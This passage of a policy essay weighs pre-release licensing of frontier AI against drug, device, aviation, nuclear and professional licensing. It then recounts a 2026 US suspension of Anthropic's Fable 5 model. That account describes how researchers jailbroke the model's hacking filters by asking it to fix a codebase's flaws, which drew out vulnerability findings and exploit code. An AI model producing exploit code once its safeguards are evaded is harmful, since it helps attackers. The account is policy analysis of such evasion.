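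Requiring a licence only at release does not stop any of that work. Suppose Marlow's rate of progress has doubled in the same way, and the agency spends three months reviewing its model. Marlow's engineers could use the model throughout the review and make what used to be six months of progress towards its successor. Stricter review at release would also give Marlow more reason to keep its best models in-house. Smith's proposal to license training and the FRONTIER Act's IVO reviews of internal models deal with this problem better than pre-release approval does.

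### How long a gate could delay a capability

A gate that covers only American developers delays a capability until a developer outside it catches up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months, and in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. If those gaps still roughly hold, refusing Marlow's model on 1 March would keep its hacking ability from the public until between June and October.

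The delay could be longer. Developers that lag behind often learn from the outputs of released models, but they could not learn from an unreleased one. The leaders' advantage may also be growing. Suppose Marlow's pace doubles while a rival three months behind keeps its current pace. An ability that Marlow reaches in six months would take the rival 15 months, widening the gap to nine months. But rivals can use AI in their research too, and a thief who copied the weights would close the gap at once.

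A few months' delay helps more against some dangers than others. In seven months, hospitals and software companies could repair many flaws if someone told them where to look. The same delay would help much less against a new pathogen, since even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

### Evidence that would settle it

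None of these cases shows how often examiners miss dangerous models. The most direct way to measure this would be for researchers to train a dangerous ability into some models, leave others alone, and give examiners the whole batch without saying which was which. The test would need many dangerous models, because even examiners who caught 20 out of 20 could have a long-run miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Having developers' own staff examine the same batch would also show whether outside review adds anything.

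To check their judgments about harm, the examiners could record a dated prediction of how people would use each model before its release, and publish it a year later beside what happened. The comparison would reveal errors like the one about GPT-2, which no test of a model's abilities would catch.

To judge how many dangerous models a national licensing review would cover, somebody would have to track particular abilities, since averages across benchmarks may hide large differences between, say, hacking and biology. The useful measure is the number of months between the first closed model that can take down a hospital network and the first such model that anyone can download. A review achieves little if that gap is one or two months, however good its examiners are, but even a mediocre review could give hospitals enough time to prepare if the gap is 12 months or more.

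## What pre-approval has done in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and the professions

Nobody has run such tests on AI examiners, but regulators in other fields have decided for most of a century what companies may sell, fly or build. Supporters of AI licensing cite thalidomide and the safety of airliners, while opponents cite delayed drugs, abandoned reactors and the licensing of hairdressers. Economists have studied most of these fields, and their findings are narrower than either side suggests.

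### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in 1956 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries later prescribed it for morning sickness. The American company Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell it. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a newly hired medical officer named Frances Kelsey resisted intense pressure from the company and refused to approve the drug because the clinical evidence was insufficient. About a year later, foreign health officials linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies.

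Pre-approval succeeded here, but under a fairly weak law. The 1938 act required evidence of safety, and an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The act left experimental use almost unregulated. Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Merrell used that exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 Americans took them, including at least 624 pregnant women, and ten women who took them early in pregnancy had deformed babies. The FDA's count of 17 American cases probably includes women who got the drug abroad.

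An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, because Marlow could give its model to 20,000 "research partners" while the examiners were still reviewing its application.

In October 1962 Congress put human drug trials under FDA supervision and required, with some exceptions, the consent of the people in them. The same law ended automatic approval and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices, which began in 1959, two years before the birth defects caused by thalidomide came to light.

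The Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed even under the 1962 law, because laboratories tested drugs on rats and mice, which are far less sensitive to it than human embryos are. If the researchers are right, Kelsey's delay protected Americans mainly because news of the harm arrived from Europe while she was still asking for data.

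A slow approval process has the real advantage of letting a country see a product's harms abroad before allowing it at home, but this depends on other countries going first and on the harm staying there. Thalidomide sold in Germany did not endanger pregnant women in the United States who never took it, whereas an AI model released in Germany could be used to hack and shut down an American hospital.

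### Peltzman's missing drugs

Between 1951 and 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had marketed before) a year in the United States. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how much of this fall the 1962 drug amendments had caused, and whether patients were worse off as a result.

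Peltzman built a statistical model of the years up to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. For later years, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. He therefore attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments. A comparison with Britain supported his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

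The missing drugs were a loss to patients only if they would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing bad drugs, sales should have dropped as the doctors learned from experience. Yet new chemical entities from 1960–62 had an average of 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He used prices and sales to estimate what patients would have gained from the missing drugs, subtracted the small savings on useless ones, and arrived at a net loss of roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He warned readers not to take the figures too literally.

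The Senate received this poorly. According to Seidman, the FDA objected at hearings in early 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962, though Peltzman's model had allowed for that. The agency also said the number of truly important new drugs had barely changed in 22 years. Peltzman later replied that "important" was a subjective label, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson kept demanding that he name one valuable drug Americans were missing. Peltzman pointed out that he was not a pharmacologist, and that much of the loss came from drugs nobody had developed. He did mention two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol's maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it had damaged patients' eyes and blinded some of them.

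The more important dispute is whether steady sales show that a drug works. The 1962 law required a review of drugs approved since 1938, and the FDA eventually judged about one-third of them ineffective. If doctors had kept prescribing the ineffective drugs for years, Peltzman's test could not have detected the waste. Part of the disagreement arises because Peltzman's main calculation covered only new chemicals, while the official review also covered combinations of older drugs, which medical experts criticised heavily.

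One of Peltzman's own checks gives the law some support. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. He argued that waste had fallen only because there were fewer new drugs of every kind, so an arbitrary quota would have worked as well.

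The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs in Britain and the United States and also concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. His work had more influence at the FDA, perhaps because he argued about medicine rather than consumer surplus. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Agency staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs had distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. Some of the delay that critics blamed on the law had therefore come from one person's discretion. After 1972, FDA managers began to remove such bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell was telling the Senate that the agency had improved markedly.

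Peltzman's number supports the case against some kinds of AI licensing more than others. His article left safety aside and measured the cost of a law whose main new requirement was proof that drugs work. The number is therefore quite relevant to Tutt's proposal, which would require algorithms to be effective as well as safe, but less relevant to a review limited to whether Marlow's model can attack a hospital. Safety tests can also grow, however. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to market a product in 1938 and about 72,000 to market another in 1968.

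### What happened when the FDA sped up

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the agency agreed to faster timetables in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency's goal became to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The fees paid for some of this speed, and by 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

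Philipson, Sun and two other economists estimated that faster FDA drug reviews produced $18 billion to $31 billion in benefits for patients and companies, while any loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. They also estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that the FDA later withdrew.

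The supposed upper limit on the harm looks too low. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 and Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The economists attributed only 1,349 deaths to it because they relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, and doctors and patients never report most side effects. In 2005 a study led by the FDA's David Graham used Californian medical records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44% of these were fatal, the drug killed at least 38,700 people. At the economists' figure of 16.2 years lost per death, that is about 627,000 years of life, twice their highest estimate of the years gained from all the faster reviews.

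An FDA official dismissed the deaths Graham estimated as the product of a mathematical model, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even without the new timetable. The recalculation therefore does not prove that faster review did more harm than good, but it does show how a single mistake about a widely used product can outweigh years of good decisions. AI examiners would face the same problem, because hundreds of millions of people can start using a new model within weeks.

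Daniel Carpenter studied how deadlines affected the FDA's decisions. His first article compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with all others. The FDA found errors in his data, which he corrected without changing his conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later needed the most severe type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

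In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a longer period and more measures of safety. They found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved in the rush had more problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials were cutting short their final discussions about labels and risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out other obvious explanations. After fixing both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link between last-minute approvals and later problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's defenders also had an interest in the answer.

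Later evidence tends to support Carpenter. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 32% had a safety problem after approval. The rate of problems was 1.9 times as high for those approved near a deadline, but less than half as high for those approved in under 200 days. Quick approvals may have been safer because the evidence was clear, while officials probably spent longest on the difficult cases and then ran out of time.

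This matters for the 30-day limit that *Freedman* might require of an AI agency. If Marlow's model will be approved by default at the deadline, examiners who are still unsure about it on day 29 have a reason to stop examining it.

The FDA also approves some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit and asks for proof later. Withdrawing them can take years. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes Makena, which the agency approved in 2011 to prevent premature births because it raised a hormone level. A later trial found no meaningful benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that drugs approved through such faster routes need safety action more often than others. These drugs tend to treat sicker patients, who may accept more risk.

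An emergency can greatly strengthen the case for faster approval. *Peltzman Revisited* calls the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 unprecedented. Those vaccines had still gone through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so they support speeding up pre-approval more than abolishing it.

### Devices and the cost of going first

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. A tongue depressor needs almost no review, while a new pacemaker usually needs clinical evidence and full approval. For devices in between, a company can often get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

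*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern's study of high-risk medical devices, found that the first company to enter a new category spent 34% longer in review than the companies that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. By a rough calculation, the extra wait added 7% or more to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found that the first company got through review faster than later ones.

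Stern found that the novelty of pioneers' technology explained little of their longer wait. Reviews were shorter once the FDA had published guidance on the evidence it wanted for a type of device. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they are less able to afford a long wait. An agency could therefore reduce the delay without lowering its safety standard by telling Marlow in advance which tests its model had to pass.

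*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares established types of medical device that the FDA moved into a less strictly regulated category with types whose rules stayed the same. This makes its evidence stronger than a before-and-after comparison. Deregulation increased the number and quality of new technologies, especially from small and inexperienced firms. More companies entered the market, and the prices of related medical procedures fell.

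After medical devices moved to a lighter regulatory category, serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase, and the rate of adverse events fell for some types of device. Rogers suggests that lawsuits explain the improvement. Full federal approval shields a manufacturer from many claims under state law, so a company whose device moves to a lighter category loses some of that protection and has more reason to be careful. If that is right, offering AI developers legal protection in return for certification, as Ball proposes, could make them less careful.

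But the FDA chose device types it already understood, often after years of use. The study doesn't show what would happen if the agency waived review for a completely new kind of implant, which is more comparable to a frontier model.

Lighter review of devices has also failed badly. In 2010 DePuy recalled an artificial hip that had been implanted in about 93,000 patients and was shedding metal into some of them. The FDA had cleared a version of it as equivalent to earlier products. In 2013 three researchers traced the claim of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades, and found that some of those devices had left the market because they failed so often. AI developers who want to skip review could similarly present each new model as an update of the last, until small changes add up to a model very different from the one examiners tested.

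### Airliners and the 737 MAX

Supporters of licensing have their most impressive numbers in aviation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of being killed on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Regulators had to approve every new type of airliner throughout that period.

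No one can say how much of the improvement in airline safety came from pre-approval, because no comparable country let manufacturers sell airliners without it. Engines became more reliable, simulators improved pilots' training, and new instruments warned crews of mountains. Much of the system's success came from learning after approval, as investigators published the causes of crashes and pilots could report their own mistakes in confidence. Airlines also had their own reasons to want safe aircraft, because crashes could drive passengers away.

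The approval process itself can go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the new one without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was required. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command.

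The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Such delegation was decades old, and accident rates had fallen throughout that time. But the FAA had appointed these employees itself until 2009, when it adopted a system that let Boeing's managers choose and supervise them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's investigation.

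Late in development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and let a single sensor activate it. Important FAA officials did not learn of this crucial change. The agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

A faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It reminded pilots of an emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

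The House investigators thought the FAA's managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on several safety questions, which fits the definition of regulatory capture well. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions put more weight on the FAA's lack of information, and found that the agency had never had a full picture of what MCAS did. The two explanations support each other, since officials who lack their own information have to trust the company. Capture hurt Boeing in the end, because the aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, at a cost to the company of around $20 billion.

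The MCAS case is evidence against letting an AI developer's own staff grant the approval, but it doesn't show that government employees would have noticed MCAS without being told. A rule that the assessment must be reopened whenever the product becomes more powerful would have addressed the failure more directly. Under that rule, Marlow would be reassessed if an update let the model work unsupervised for eight hours instead of one.

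### Nuclear power and rules that changed during construction

For most of the period when American utilities were building reactors, a company needed a permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor kept tightening the requirements during construction, so engineers sometimes had to rip out work they had just finished. According to figures cited by the physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, regulatory changes over the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41% and the piping by 50%. He calculated that this "ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after inflation.

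Later work attributes much less to safety rules. In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues linked roughly a third of the cost increase they studied at American plants to safety requirements. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987, and workers on site also got less done per hour. The two estimates differ largely in how they treat knock-on effects. If hundreds of workers have to wait for revised drawings because a new rule was introduced halfway through construction, Cohen attributes the cost to the rule, while an accountant may record it as low productivity.

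Jessica Lovering and two co-authors found in 2016 that reactor construction costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, which also requires licenses. If they are right, a country can require approval without making plants ever more expensive, perhaps by building the same design repeatedly under stable rules. Critics replied that the study left out interest paid during construction and relied on South Korean figures that nobody outside the industry had audited.

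Requiring one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to run it meant that a company could finish a plant and never be allowed to open it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and received its full federal licence in 1989, but New York's government had refused to help plan an evacuation and arranged to close the plant, which never sold power commercially. Congress and the regulator have since allowed companies to get a single combined licence before construction. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got one in 2012 and still cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion, so unpredictable licensing was not the industry's only problem.

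Against these costs, supporters can point out that no member of the American public is known to have died of radiation from a commercial reactor accident. But when a reactor isn't built and a utility burns coal instead, the pollution kills people, who wouldn't know that a licensing decision had contributed. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces around eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 196 people a year at that rate.

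### Licensed workers

About a fifth of American workers need a government licence to do their jobs. In a 2023 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing an occupation raised its wages by about 15% and reduced the number of people in it by about 29%.

The model also accounted for the extra value customers place on licensed workers, which offset only 80% of the extra price. Workers recovered 60% of the cost of the required training through higher pay. Overall, licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and customers from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of that loss.

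This is careful evidence for Friedman's complaint about barbers, but it has little bearing on his more radical complaint about doctors. Every state licenses surgeons, so comparing states cannot show what would happen if surgeons did not need a licence. Kleiner and Soltas also inferred quality from what customers were willing to pay. Customers who cannot recognise bad work will misjudge its value, and the price leaves out harm to anyone else.

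In riskier work, licences have sometimes saved lives. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities introduced licensing for midwives at different times. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied this period and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%. The requirements were often basic, such as some training and clean equipment.

Professional licensing boards run by practitioners can also use their power against competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, many of them to non-dentists who charged less to whiten teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board is open to antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. An AI licensing panel staffed by people from the largest laboratories would invite suspicion that it was shielding those laboratories from competition.

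### How far the comparisons reach

| Field | Speed of change | Whether harm is reversible | Ease of testing | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A new drug takes around a decade | Sales can stop, but injuries often last | Trials detect common effects well and rare ones poorly | Takes a factory, and patents delay rivals |
| Medical devices | Frequent small revisions | Removing an implant takes surgery | Good for parts, harder for long-term use | Takes a manufacturer |
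| Airliners | A new type takes many years | Grounding prevents further crashes | Good, with millions of flights to learn from | Very hard |
| Reactors | Designs last for decades | Contamination can last for generations | Good for parts, but accidents are mostly modelled | Very hard |
| Professions | Slow | Depends on the job | Exams test knowledge better than conduct | Each worker has to train |
| Frontier AI | New models every few months | A company can withdraw a private model but not published weights | Tests can reveal a danger but rarely rule one out | Anyone with the weights can copy them in hours |

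Estimates from these other fields probably understate the cost of delay in AI, because AI changes much faster. The 7.2 months that a pioneering device company loses matter little over a product's long life, but the same delay would take up more than half of the 12 months in which Marlow's model earns money. Clear guidance should shorten AI reviews as it did for devices, although an agency would have to rewrite it every year or so. Rules that change halfway through a project would hurt AI developers less than they hurt reactor builders, because AI projects finish much sooner.

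The findings most favourable to light regulation come from products and services whose harms are limited. A patient injured by a deregulated device can sue its maker, and a customer with a bad haircut can go elsewhere. The results from Rogers and from Kleiner and Soltas are therefore good reason not to license ordinary AI uses such as tutoring or bookkeeping, but a much weaker reason to exempt a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because no court could make the company pay for the damage.

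Aviation's record does not transfer to catastrophic AI risks either. Aviation regulators learned from thousands of accidents and near misses, and an AI developer could learn in the same way from wrong answers or minor security failures if it had to report them. Epidemics are too rare to learn about this way. Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to study, so they calculate how often pumps, valves and operators fail in combination. They can do this because each pump has a known failure rate, but examiners cannot break a language model into components with known failure rates.

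AI differs most from these fields in how easily it can be copied, which weakens the supporters' analogies in particular. People can't download an aircraft that the FAA has refused to certify, but if an American agency refuses to license a model, a foreign company may publish an equivalent one a few months later. The number of lives saved by drug and aircraft regulators therefore overstates what national licensing could achieve against open-weight models.

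The evidence about how companies and officials behave transfers best to AI. Merrell used an exemption for research to reach 20,000 patients, and Boeing made its software more powerful after the FAA had formed a view of it. One suspicious official could hold up a whole class of heart drugs, and reviewers may have been less careful as deadlines approached. None of this behaviour depended on the details of drugs or aircraft, so an AI agency should expect all of it. The estimated sizes of the effects transfer less well. For example, multiplying the AI industry's revenue by Peltzman's 5–10% would not give a reliable estimate of the cost of licensing.

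## How the United States controlled model releases in 2026

In June 2026 American officials took a frontier model off the market. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and the government has kept most of its reasons and rules secret. Supporters and opponents of AI licensing both cite the episode, so their debate no longer relies only on comparisons with drugs, aircraft and reactors.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

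Officials influenced releases before they had a written procedure. Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, with about 50 organisations. When the company wanted to add another 70, the White House objected, partly on national-security grounds.

O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that President Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the order gave the government 30 days to test a model; officials had earlier considered 90.

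The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which would get the model early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

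Suppose Marlow joins, and wants hospital security teams to have its coding model on 1 February, a month before the public. The government could have the model from 2 January, because the 30 days end when the trusted partners get it. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. Marlow's drug model would not be reviewed, because the benchmark covers only hacking.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only prevents officials from citing the voluntary framework as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws, including export controls, and a third prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

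The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers stay out or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that hackers might target federal systems holding sensitive details of many models.

### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters meant to block hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American and British governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

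Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, and made no exception for Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed online.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the June directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not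 tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by repeatedly describing its product as a munition, which the government eventually believed.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials apparently feared that anyone could use the public model to reach the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

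Anthropic replied on 12 June that the technique was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could produce the same exploit code.

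If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday evening could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 minutes later. But Anthropic compared the models on the flaws in Amazon's report, which were evidently easy. Because every model passed, the comparison could not show which would do best on harder flaws. To answer the government's concern, somebody would have to try the same technique on difficult targets and see whether Fable 5 outperformed the others. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no such comparison. Its first statement also did not mention the exploit code, so its description of the finding as minor was somewhat incomplete.

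Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is good evidence in the company's favor, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the executive order into effect.

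### Approval for Anthropic, then for OpenAI

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Although the order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed preclearance, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

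The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government tests. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It stops more harmless coding requests too, so some of the burden on users remained after the controls ended.

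The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it let attackers do more than existing tools allow, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use, or was easy to find. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides could have debated specific criteria. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion if other models really could do the same.

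OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both Altman and Axios, and argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, since officials who had just shut down Anthropic's model had no need to threaten OpenAI. But the executive order had also described a staged release through trusted partners, so OpenAI might have agreed to one anyway.

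The GPT-5.6 episode also makes it harder to explain the June directive purely as a vendetta against Anthropic, because officials restrained its main rival, OpenAI, two weeks later. They did treat the companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch but Anthropic a legal order three days after its own.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk (Fortune, 2026). A person familiar with one briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Developers can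 submit a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the administration review it together.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which is odd, because nobody can withdraw them once they are public. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering whether to include them.

The secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Medical device reviews were shorter after the FDA published what evidence it wanted. If only the biggest laboratories know what the AI reviewers want, smaller developers cannot prepare for review. Marlow could ask officials whether its model is covered, but could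 not check the answer.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks. Marcus found nearly all of it redacted and wondered whether "mostly blank pages *are* the policy" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of them. One is the framework, which is seven pages long, and 28 are messages to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than a month before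 they had finished the framework. Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the system, and the only record the government listed on that point was a draft executive order from 24 May.

By early December there were still no reports that the government had published the framework, but the White House had set deadlines under its separate voluntary accord with AI companies.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Those are fair reasons to hide the benchmark and the names. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that he accepted the first point but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". It is hard to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing which official decides, how long a review may take, or how a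 company can object.

### What each side infers

The Cato Institute considers the result worse than an FDA for AI. A drug company can read the standard it has to meet, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal, while Anthropic got a letter without specifics. The criticism is fair, but it implies that a proper approval agency would have been better, which is awkward for opponents of licensing.

In an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the president's power is unchecked. He imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or who holds back a model when his family has invested in its competitor. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules the public might never find out. He also concedes that the action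 against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Conner also wrote the October essay that called the framework a "de facto" licensing system, so the two pieces represent one person's opinion.

Third Way drew a similar lesson, that a government veto needs a statute to govern it, and so did Anthropic on the day it lost Fable 5. Ball complains of a licence whose terms nobody knows. Congress could fix that by writing the terms into law, but this would not satisfy him, because he expects interest groups to capture any central regulator.

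Gary Marcus has wanted an FDA-style review since 2023, but he thought the directive made little sense. He predicted that it would drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories and make investors doubt that American AI companies were a safe investment. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

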